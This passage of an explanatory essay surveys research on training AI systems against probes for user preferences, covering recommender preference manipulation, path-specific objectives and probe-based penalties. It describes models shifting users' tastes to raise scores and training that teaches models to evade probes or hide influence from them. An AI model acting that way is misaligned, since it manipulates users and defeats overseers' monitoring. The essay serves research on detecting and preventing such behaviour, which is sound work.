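# Training an AI against a probe for user preferences, and whether its influence on users moves elsewhere

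## Influence on preferences, causal paths and probes

Preference manipulation is a problem in AI safety that arises when an AI system can score better on its training objective by changing what its users want. Researchers have studied it mostly in recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, articles or videos a person sees, but it can arise wherever a system learns from people's reactions. One proposed remedy uses the internal model of people that an AI learns when it deals with them. If engineers can find the part of that model that represents a user's preferences (the preference variable), they can try to train the AI so that it gains nothing by changing those preferences. They would find it with a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the AI's internal activity. The proposal combines research on incentives and causal diagrams with research on reading neural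 networks.

### Why predictable users pay

When a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The designers intended only better predictions, but both raise the score. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in a 2019 discussion that the algorithm "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". A recommender can also gain when users' tastes shift toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that this can be because more content exists for those tastes or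 because a strong taste brings more engagement than a mild one.

Whether a recommender exploits the opportunity to change users' preferences depends on how it learns. One that learns only from immediate clicks gets no feedback on how its recommendations change users later, so it does not learn to exploit those changes. Krueger and colleagues took simulated recommenders of this kind and added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection can favour a copy whose users have become more predictable, even though no copy plans for that. With the performance metric unchanged, adding population-based training made accuracy rise faster and users' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60 per cent, so only a fairly good recommender benefited from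 it.

Chatbots offer a looser parallel, because developers train them partly against preference models, which predict the responses that people will rate highly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an experiment that sampled several responses from the chatbot Claude and kept the one a preference model scored highest. The preference model sometimes scored responses with the potential to disempower the user, such as by making a value judgment on the user's behalf, above available responses without that potential. It showed no strong preference for them, and disempowerment is not the same as a shift in preferences. But here too, a score based on people's immediate reactions did not rule out influence that nobody had asked for.

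### Delicate state and the graphical test

Changing the reward so that it penalizes manipulation as well as rewarding clicks would require someone to specify which preferences a user ought to have, or which changes in them are acceptable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the environment *delicate* when it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The reward may be hard to specify because no ranking of the possible states is defensible, as with a person's political views, or because the designers cannot be trusted to describe the right ranking. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, as it might for a trading program that moves a market price. If the delicate part is the mechanism that delivers the reward, an agent that alters it may escape the penalty for doing so.

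They propose leaving preferences out of the reward and removing the agent's incentive to control them. Like Krueger and colleagues, they distinguish this from giving the agent an incentive to keep preferences fixed. People change their minds when they hear good arguments, so a system rewarded when preferences stay fixed would do better by keeping those arguments away from them.

A causal influence diagram makes it possible to say exactly when an incentive exists. It has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for utility (whatever the agent maximises) and further nodes for the rest of the situation, with arrows running from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram admits an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to utility through X. In the recommender's diagram,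 the posts it shows affect the user's later opinions, and those opinions affect clicks, so the recommender can have an instrumental control incentive on the later opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow runs from the posts to them, so the recommender has no such incentive on them.

The definition behind the graph compares two expected utilities. The first is the agent's expected utility under an optimal policy. The second is its expected utility under the same policy when X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while everything else the decision directly affects stays the same. If the two differ for every optimal policy, influence through X matters to the score. An earlier definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), counted any variable the agent would benefit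 from setting, whether or not it could influence that variable. Carey and colleagues remark that under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

If the test finds no path, no system with that diagram has the incentive. If it finds one, this shows only that at least one system with that diagram has the incentive, not how strong it is. *MONA* (2025) uses the test to prove that a training method for multi-step tasks leaves the agent with no control incentive over later states.

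For the recommender, the 2021 paper suggests rewarding the agent for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for true clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward. The predictions must be for the original user, before any influence from earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if offered individually. Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive on one variable is only meaningful in practice if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. If the agent can still gain reward from something that correlates with the user's opinions, it may keep making the same decisions.

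### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues extend this repair to agents that act over many steps. Here *a* is the action under evaluation, *ā* is a default action, and Z(*a*) is the course the user's preferences would take after *a*. Ordinary training maximises the return U(*a*, Z(*a*)), so the agent gets credit for any return that comes from changing the user's preferences. A path-specific objective instead maximises U(*a*, Z(*ā*)), which still counts the action's other effects but uses the preferences the user would have had if the agent had taken the default. Since Z(*ā*) does not depend on *a*, no path leads from the action through preferences to the return, so by the graphical test the agent no longer has an incentive to influence preferences.

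This requires a value for Z(*ā*). The most principled way to get one is to simulate the whole system under a trusted policy and see how preferences change. Failing that, a designer can apply a rule for how preferences tend to evolve by themselves or, more crudely, hold them at their present value. In each case, the imposed value must not depend on the action, even indirectly, or the path reopens. Beyond one step ahead, no experiment can measure the action's effects with preferences set this way, because doing so combines two histories of the same user, one in which the action was taken and one in which it never affected their preferences. The designer therefore needs a simulator or strong extra assumptions.

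In a toy example that illustrates the objective, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream before it melts. If it takes the long path, it arrives late and gets only a small reward. A person is blocking the short path, but the agent can push them into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
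| Short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total return of 10. If we treat the person's position as delicate, we compute the return with the person held on the path. Barging then doesn't clear the short path, which yields 0, so the agent does best by taking the long path, which yields 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, we hold their position fixed at "river" instead, and the agent takes the short path for a return of 10.

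Farquhar and colleagues also gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident and then made use of the result. Its average reward rose to 1.43. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, it got 0.9, compared with 1 for the version that never acts at random and −1 for the ordinary agent. They regard this readiness to adapt as an advantage, and in many settings it is one. But the objective only removes the incentive to barge and does not penalize barging itself.

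The larger experiment by Farquhar and colleagues reuses the content simulation from Krueger and colleagues, with 10 user types and 10 article types. A table of preferences gives the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article. A click makes that type of user more loyal, and so more likely to return. Being shown a topic always increases a user's interest in it, even without a click. Small neural networks make the recommendations over 2,000 steps, with population-based selection every 10 steps. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but let the recommender try to increase loyalty, on the view that a service may win loyalty by being good. They applied the path-specific objective at the selection step, scoring each recommender as if preferences had stayed at their starting values, had changed as they would under a random recommender, or had drifted by a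 fixed rule.

Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by a similar amount, though the version with the random-recommender baseline slowed it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. An older remedy from Krueger and colleagues, which rotates recommenders among separate user populations so that none benefits from its own influence, did better at first but ended with more drift. Preferences still moved in every condition, and did so somewhat even when the recommender picked articles at random.

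### Stability and the other limits

That last result illustrates Farquhar and colleagues' point that removing an incentive is not enough for safety. The delicate part of the world must also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They give the example of a program that makes a user type out a command before it deletes a folder. This guards well against accidents but gives no protection against someone who means to delete the folder. Their method suits settings like this, where accidental harm is unlikely but deliberate harm is easy. The simulated users' preferences were not stable in this sense. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, and repetition alone strengthens a taste, so good predictions shift preferences even when the recommender has no incentive to shift them.

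Real users may be no more stable. The content that best fits a person's present outlook might also radicalise them, in which case an agent that only looks for interesting material would radicalise them as a side effect. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) studies recommenders that assume users' tastes are fixed, even though those tastes change in response to what users see. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a single example can refute stability, while proving it seems hard. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for political preferences, because these already withstand pressure from many sides, but their experiments do not test this hypothesis.

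Other researchers penalise or limit the preference shift itself. Carroll and colleagues penalise a recommender for moving preferences away from "safe shifts", such as the changes users would undergo with a random recommender. By their measure, in simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35 per cent worse than a short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than the penalised one. The method is cautious, since no list of safe shifts is complete and the penalty also falls on harmless policies. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences relative to a baseline. The trade-off between preventing influence and avoiding excessive caution may be unavoidable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, and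 finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Someone has to draw the causal graph, and in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. Deciding which variables count as delicate is an ethical judgment. The method also needs at least partial observation of the delicate state, which is hard when that state is in someone's head. The recommender experiment avoided this last problem because its preferences were stored in a table that the researchers could read and reset, but no such table exists for real people.

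### What a probe would supply

The AI itself may contain a substitute in its learned world model, the part that predicts what will happen, including how users will react, and that it acquired from data rather than from a programmer. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also applies the term to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. There are theoretical reasons to expect capable agents to have a world model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that a sufficiently general goal-directed agent must encode such a model in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output, because those activations determine its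 behaviour.

If so, a recommender that copes well with many users in many situations should carry information about how they will react, which depends largely on what they like. The theorems do not imply that this information sits in one place, or in a form that matches what people would call their preferences. Carroll and colleagues did not have to search for it, because they built their user model so that it must output an estimate of preferences, which a known rule then converts into predicted choices. A general-purpose model has no such output, so someone who wants the estimate has to look for it inside the model.

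A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of interest from a much larger model's activations. As Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers run the larger model on examples for which the property is already known, record its activations at some layer, and train the probe on them. A linear probe's reading is *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a learned direction and *b* an offset. Probes were first used to understand what networks compute at each layer, as in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They now have practical uses as well. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed probes now deployed in Google's Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

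Probes are appealing largely because they take little extra compute, since the model produces its activations anyway. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built matched a language-model monitor with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Belinkov cautions that a successful probe shows the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A preference probe would have both weaknesses, and its reading might also differ from what the user really wants.

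A probe on the learned world model is still attractive for the path-specific objective, which needs a value for the delicate variable both as things stand and under the default action. The probe can supply these values with little effort and without asking the user anything. Training can use the probe's reading in several ways, and in all of them the reading helps determine which behaviour gets reinforced.

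### When the reading becomes a target

At that point Goodhart's law applies. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once authorities used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. People trust a measure because it agrees with the thing it measures across some range of ordinary cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that such a correlation does not imply that the policy with the highest measure also has the highest true value. Training searches for policies with high measures and may well find them outside the range where the measure and the true value agreed.

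This tendency of training to favour whatever raises the score, intended or not, is called optimization pressure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the best-known demonstration, a 2023 result by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They trained agents against a learned model of human judgment and checked them against a second, fixed model that stood in for the truth. The training score kept climbing, while the fixed model's score rose and then fell.

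According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), however, the outcome depends on how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the measure's error. When extreme errors are comparatively rare, raising the measure keeps improving the true goal. As they become more common, raising it further stops helping and then does harm.

Unlike a thermometer or an exam, which stays outside the thing it measures, a probe reads activations inside the network being trained. Training in response to the reading can therefore also change what the reading means. If the reading stays constant, the AI may have left the user's preferences alone, but it may also now represent those preferences somewhere else, or influence the user in a way the probe was not trained to detect. The designers of the click-predicting recommender faced the same ambiguity, because its score could improve in the way they intended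 or in some other way.

If training removes any benefit an AI gets from changing a preference probe's reading, does its influence on the user stop, or continue along a route the probe doesn't measure? This is now a practical question, because *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains language models directly against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. Most of the available evidence comes from properties like these rather than from preferences.

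## How a probe reading becomes a training signal

A probe reads a model without changing it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and a probe's reading becomes a training signal only if it affects those adjustments. Engineers can add the reading to the quantity that training minimizes, subtract it from a reward, use it to rank responses, or overwrite the preference variable with a default value before they compute the reward. Each choice puts optimization pressure on a different part of the system.

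### Adding the reading to the loss

Training minimises a quantity called the loss. Its gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and every training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. When the probe's reading is part of the loss, the gradient calculation runs backwards through the probe and into the layers that produced the activations.

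Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on a small language model, Gemma-3-1B. They wanted it to learn from toxic online comments without becoming toxic itself. On 10,000 such comments they minimised

L = L_LM + λ·p(h)

Here L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, *h* is the average of the activations at one layer, *p(h)* is the probe's estimated probability of toxicity, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training updated only the language model and kept the probe frozen.

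For a linear reading *w·h + b*, the gradient with respect to the activations is *w* for every input. Converting the reading to a probability changes the gradient's size but not its direction. Every step therefore pushes the activations in the same direction, against *w*, and the penalty is the same whether the model has stopped representing toxicity or represents it along another direction. The gradient also reaches only the layers up to the one where the probe is applied. Because the comments come from a dataset, the penalty acts on how the model represents text that somebody else wrote and involves no comparison between possible responses. A preference penalty of this kind would push the model to represent less of what a user wants, which is not the same as influencing the user less.

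Training can also hold the activations at a reference value instead of driving a probe's reading down. Cao (2026) used this approach in *Making Your LLMs More Objective* to try to make chatbots refuse the same requests whatever character their operator's instructions assigned them, such as "blunt and brutally honest". Cao measured how each assigned trait shifted the activations on harmful requests, and found that four directions captured between 77 and 79 per cent of the variation in those shifts in each of three models. Training then penalised the squared distance, along the chosen directions only, between the model's activations with a trait and those of a frozen copy (saved before training and never updated) without one. Pushing the activations past the reference value is not rewarded, which is an improvement if neither a high nor a low value of the variable is better. But the method deliberately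 leaves the other directions unconstrained, so it does not penalise any influence a trait has through them.

### Subtracting the reading from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones likelier. The probe can supply part of the score. *Shaping & Monitoring* describes a version that charges for an unwanted concept token by token, a token being a word or part of one. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the reward for a response is

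r = R − λ Σ γ^(t−1) ρ_t

where *R* is the reward for the task, ρ_t is the concept's score at the *t*-th token and γ is a discount on later tokens. The training algorithm treats *r* as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. After each update, the changed model generates fresh responses and the process repeats.

One reason to train against a probe is that it can cost less than other graders. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a model to retract or correct false claims in its own answers. They first used a large language model with web search to grade sample corrections, then trained probes to predict those grades from the activations of a frozen copy of the model being trained. They multiplied the probe's score by scores for legibility and staying on topic, so that a high score on one could not make up for failing another. They estimate that 300 training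 steps would have cost about $344,000 with the original grader, compared with about $3,800 with the probes.

The same subtraction can work without any training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, studied chatbots that praise a poem because the user has said they like it. Their probe read the activations of the reward model, a separate network that predicts human ratings, and they subtracted the probe's sycophancy score from that network's reward. They chose λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward did. A chatbot wrote up to 32 responses, and they kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses grew, selecting by the original reward made the feedback more sycophantic, and selecting by the corrected reward made it less sycophantic. This is evidence that the probe can pick out less sycophantic responses from those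 a chatbot already writes. The chatbot's weights never changed, so the experiment gives little evidence of how it would adapt to the penalty in training.

### The two terms of the gradient

Adding a reading to a loss and subtracting it from a reward can look like the same thing with the sign reversed. To see why they differ, let π(*y*) be the probability that the model produces response *y*, and let *h(y)* be its activations on that response. The designer wants a high value of

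J = E[R(y) − λp(h(y))] = Σ π(y)[R(y) − λp(h(y))]

where E is the average over responses the model generates and the sum runs over all possible responses. The weights appear twice, because they determine both how likely each response is and what activations go with it. By the product rule,

∇J = Σ ∇π(y)[R(y) − λp(h(y))] − λ Σ π(y)∇p(h(y))

Since ∇π(*y*) = π(*y*)∇log π(*y*), both sums can be written as averages over generated responses:

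∇J = E[(R − λp)∇log π(y)] − λE[∇p(h(y))]

The first term makes responses with a high reward and a low reading more likely. The second lowers the reading on a given response by changing the activations, even if the text stays the same. Standard policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, treats the reading as a fixed number and so omits the second term. Wehner and Fritz's loss contained only the second term, because their text came from a dataset and the penalty didn't depend on the probabilities of different responses.

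Suppose a model gives two responses equally often. Both earn a task reward of 1, but their probe readings are 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 1, each score is the reward minus the reading, so the average score is 0.5. The model can raise the average to 0.9 by always giving the second response. It can also raise it to 1 without changing its responses, by altering its activations so that both readings fall to zero.

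The two-term formula is much older than probe training. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) give it in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* for any case where the parameters affect both a probability distribution and the loss on its outcomes. They call the first part the score-function estimator and the second the pathwise derivative. The score-function part needs only the value of the loss, so it works even if the loss jumps at a threshold. However, its estimates tend to be noisier. The pathwise part needs the derivative of the loss. With a probe, that derivative identifies which direction in the activations to move away from, whereas a reward is one number for a whole response.

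In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training keeps only one part, though for a different penalty. They studied the KL penalty, a common term in reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving far from its starting behaviour. Some training programs put it in the reward, which keeps only the score-function part, and others put it in the loss, which keeps only the pathwise part. When a model trains on its own fresh responses, putting it in both gives the correct gradient up to a constant factor. For the simplest estimate of the penalty, the reward alone is enough, because the pathwise part is the average of ∇log π(*y*), which is zero since the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Putting this estimate in the loss therefore adds nothing to the gradient on average, and in their experiments it sometimes made training unstable.

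A probe penalty has no such cancellation. Its pathwise part is generally not zero, so training on a reward that includes the probe reading does not follow the true gradient of J. In Shah and colleagues' terms, this is a bias. It may be useful to a designer who wants to keep the probe accurate, because the missing pathwise part is what would move the activations directly.

The cancellation does matter for when to read a user's preferences. If the probe reads them from the user's message, before the model has replied, the reading is the same for every possible reply. Subtracting it from the reward then contributes nothing to the gradient on average, so it cannot favour one reply over another. To discourage influence, the reward would have to use a reading taken after the reply, such as the model's prediction of what the user will want next. Adding the earlier reading to the loss, however, would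 distort the model's picture of the user without penalising anything the model does to them.

### Why activations drift anyway

Leaving out the second term does not hold the activations still, because the same weights produce both the response and the activations. Suppose one training step makes response *y* likelier. To a first approximation, the reading on some other fixed response *y′* changes by

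η·A·∇p(h(y′))·∇log π(y)

where η is the step size and *A* is how far the score of *y* exceeded the average. The reading stays put only if the two gradients happen to be at right angles, and nothing in training arranges that.

This drift is a by-product, and the reading can go up as well as down. Policy-gradient training compares responses with one another, so it does little to reinforce a fall that all readings share. But a developer who saves several versions of the model and keeps the one with the best total score does reward such a fall, much as population-based selection rewarded recommenders whose users had become predictable. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for evading a harmfulness probe, without passing gradients through the probe. They found that activations shifted even on identical text, though changes in the text accounted for about 70 per cent of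 the lost detections.

It is unclear how much harder a probe is to break without gradients. The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* draws the same distinction between the two designs and leaves this question open. One commenter on the essay guesses that reinforcement learning could even be worse, because it might teach a model to evade many probes at once, while gradients through one probe would mostly teach it to evade that one.

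### Ranking responses

A reading can also decide which of two responses counts as better. This is called preference training, but the preferences are judgments between responses and need not have anything to do with the preference variable. Wehner and Fritz had the original model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The reply with the lowest toxicity reading became the preferred one and the reply with the highest became the rejected one. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for a pair is −log σ(*m*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and

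m = β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]

The preferred reply is *y⁺*, the rejected one is *y⁻*, π₀ is the model before training, and β controls how closely training ties the model to π₀. Differentiating gives

−β·σ(−m)·[∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

The probe reading does not appear in this expression because it is used only to choose the pair. Changing how the model represents toxicity can't improve a ranking that is already fixed, so training rewards only making some replies more likely and others less likely. Activations may still drift, for the reason given above. If the developer has the updated model write new replies and ranks them by the model's new activations, that drift can affect the next round of labels.

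Labels made with a probe include the probe's mistakes. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulates human raters who like a lie unless a detector exposes it. The raters give an undetected lie a value of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so they prefer an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time. The paper uses the detector only for labelling, and uses the labels either in DPO or to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces new, unlabelled responses, and the reward model predicts how they would have been labelled. Training then favours responses that the reward model scores highly, including text unlike anything the detector has processed.

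Judging responses one at a time can also miss an effect that builds up across many of them. In an experiment on sycophancy, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found that very few training examples looked sycophantic on their own, and that neither filtering the data nor penalising individual answers helped. It attributes this to the model learning sycophancy from the data as a whole. Penalising the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction did stop sycophancy from rising, and preserved the other gains from training. A recommender could have a worse version of this problem, since a year of posts may change a user's taste a lot even if each post barely changes it.

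### Replacing the variable

The path-specific objective does not score the reading at all, but computes the reward U(*a*, Z(*ā*)) with the user's preferences on their default course. With a linear probe, one way to do this is to edit the activations before computing the reward:

h′ = h + (z̄ − z)w/‖w‖²

Here *z* is the current reading and *z̄* the default. The edit changes the activations only along *w*, so that the probe's reading on the edited activations *h′* is exactly *z̄*. A model of the user then predicts clicks from *h′*, and reinforcement learning trains the recommender on the predicted clicks. The designer cannot do the same with real clicks, because the person who clicked already had whatever preferences the recommender had given them, and subtracting a reading from the click does not remove the effect of those preferences.

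Farquhar and colleagues also require the default to be independent of the recommender's current policy, not just of the action. Otherwise, the standard guarantees that training will settle on a solution no longer apply.

An invented example shows how replacement differs from a penalty. A user's taste for cycling videos is growing by 1 unit for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and each unit brings one extra click. The recommender can show one of four posts. The reading is the measured shift in taste. The penalty subtracts three times the reading, while the replacement sets the shift to its default of 1.

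| Post | Clicks from the post itself | True shift in taste | Reading | Ordinary score | With penalty | With replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Nudges the taste upward | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Suppresses the new interest | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Nudges, mostly unseen by the probe | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Among the first three posts, ordinary training picks the nudge. The penalty picks the post that suppresses the user's new interest, because it rewards a reading near zero regardless of who caused the change. Replacement gives all three posts the same credit for the user's taste, so it picks the plain post, which is the best in other respects.

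Under a penalty, a falsely low reading also raises the score. If training altered the activations so that the probe read 0 for the plain post while the taste still grew by 1, the post's penalised score would rise from 4 to 7. Under replacement, the default overwrites the reading, so a false reading doesn't raise the score by itself.

Both corrections fail on the last post. The probe registers only 1 of its 4 units, and the other 3 reach the predicted clicks through activations that the probe does not read. Replacement leaves those activations alone, so the recommender gets full credit for them. Ordinary training scores the two nudges equally, at 9 each, but the penalty gives the unseen one a 9-point advantage and replacement gives it a 3-point advantage. A penalty makes each hidden unit of influence worth λ, however few clicks it produces, while replacement makes it worth only those clicks.

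Farquhar and colleagues' proof is consistent with this failure. It cuts every arrow into the delicate state but leaves open the paths from an action to the reward through everything else, because the agent needs them to do anything useful. A second copy of the user's preferences, say in their viewing history or along another direction in the learned world model, would be a proxy of the kind Carey and colleagues warned about.

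### What researchers have trained against

Apart from Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, which needed no probe, the experiments described here concern toxicity, sycophancy, false claims, lying, harmful content and the effect of assigned traits on refusals. In many of them, the activations came from a reward model, a frozen copy or the original model before training began, rather than from the model being trained. In those cases *h* does not depend on the weights that training adjusts, so the second term of the gradient is zero. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model can change the activations its probe reads.

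A low reading is a sensible training target for lying or toxicity, because less of either is better, but a user preference, such as a taste for cycling, has no correct level to use as a target.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model against a probe for its user's preferences and then tested whether it still influenced the user in another way. Two lines of work come close. The first, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), builds a compact representation of what a language model believes about its user, covering 13 attributes that include education, interaction style and trust in AI. Linear probes can read those beliefs, and injecting a direction into the representation changes them, which in turn affects what the model refuses. The method steers these beliefs but does not train the model to stop exploiting them.

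The other paper, *FedAU2* (2025), is closer to recommenders. It trains recommender systems to hide attributes such as gender from their numerical user profiles. In its test, an attacker who knows the attribute for 20 per cent of users tries to infer it for the remaining 80 per cent. This is a serious check on whether the information is gone, because the attacker can learn afresh from the trained profiles. But it measures what a profile reveals about a user, and a recommender could pass it while still changing what that user likes.

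## What a preference probe captures and what it misses

Penalties and replacements act only on what the probe detects, so they can work no better than the probe did before training disturbed it. Studies of *user models*, the representations that language models form of the people they talk to, give some idea of how well a preference probe might work at that point. Most of these studies probe for traits such as age, gender or education, and only a few probe for anything like a taste or an opinion.

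### Reading traits from a conversation

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot interface that shows people what the model has inferred about them. They trained two sets of linear probes on the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B, with one probe in each set for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The training conversations had GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat play a user with an assigned trait. "Reading" probes used activations after an added prompt asking the model about the user, and were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. "Control" probes used activations at the end of the user's message, and were right 91 to 96 per cent of the time.

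They then pushed the activations along each probe's direction and checked whether the chatbot's answers changed to suit the new trait. These edits succeeded 93 to 100 per cent of the time with the control probes, but only 80 to 93 per cent with the reading probes. The control probes steered better even though they read less accurately, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses a probe's direction. With real users, accuracy was 78 per cent after six turns, and lower for women.

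Viegas (2024), who co-wrote the dashboard study, asked in a talk whether the model contains "a world model or a word model". If someone writes that they own a Rolls-Royce, the socioeconomic probe outputs "wealthy". That output could reflect an inference about the person or just an association between the car's name and wealth.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using any language model's activations. It was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. Every published reading probe scored within the classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scored below it. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent, so it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the text.

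This doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the user. The simulated users were meant to reveal their traits, so a probe had almost no room to do better than a text classifier. Garg tested probes for whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations were right 97 per cent of the time, while a text classifier trained and tested the same way was at chance. These data include no such test for user traits, and the steering results remain the better evidence that the model uses something like them. A preference probe would need this harder test, because a user whose taste is being changed may never mention it.

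### What the model acts on

A model can act on a mistaken belief about its user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce distinguished a user's true attribute from the model's *revealed belief* about it. To find the revealed belief, they continued the conversation with a request whose answer depends on the attribute, then asked another language model to infer the assumed value from the answer. For example, the model's answer to a question about renewing a driver's licence can reveal which nationality it assumes. To find the assumed gender in real conversations, they asked the model to write an imaginary obituary or the summary box for a Wikipedia biography of the user.

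They trained decoders for two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each decoder is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to take in activations and answer questions about the user in ordinary language. The training data was synthetic, covered 80 kinds of user attribute, and was filtered to keep examples where the model's behaviour fitted the intended attribute. On real conversations, the smaller model's decoder matched users' reported gender 61 per cent of the time and the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the model gave the reported gender 56 per cent of the time. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders. That probe's labels came from the users, so it learned about them and was less accurate about the model's beliefs.

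Choi and colleagues also tested whether changing a decoder's prediction would change the model's behaviour. They left the model's weights alone and adjusted its activations over 20 gradient steps, until the decoder predicted a different attribute. When the decoder used every layer, both the prediction and the model's answers generally changed. The answers changed much less than the prediction with a decoder that used a single middle layer, even though the two decoders had been about equally good at predicting attributes.

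This experiment closely resembles the problem with a probe penalty. Following the gradient produced activations that gave the target reading on the single-layer decoder but left much of the behaviour in place, even though the model had no further training in the meantime. The decoder is more complicated than a linear probe, and it read attributes such as gender, country and occupation rather than preferences. But the experiment shows that a decoder can read an attribute accurately and still be a poor tool for controlling behaviour, even before any training has rewarded the model for evading it.

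*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* found a similar difference between two directions at the same layer. The first came from the average difference in raw activations between two groups of users. The second came from a compact representation of the model's beliefs, trained so that a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation would give the same answers about the user. On Llama 3.1, pushing along the first direction changed 21 per cent of the model's answers about the user to the target value, compared with 78 per cent for the second and 13 per cent for a random direction. However, the second direction also changed 37 per cent of answers about attributes it was not aimed at.

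The same paper compared probes trained on users' statements of their own attributes with probes trained on ordinary conversations. On a 0-to-1 score that weights all possible values equally, the probes trained on statements scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more statements of the same form, but only about 0.4 on ordinary conversations. Probes trained on raw activations from ordinary conversations scored about 0.7 on them. A preference probe trained on people announcing what they like would probably perform far better in testing than in use.

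### Readings that shift during a conversation

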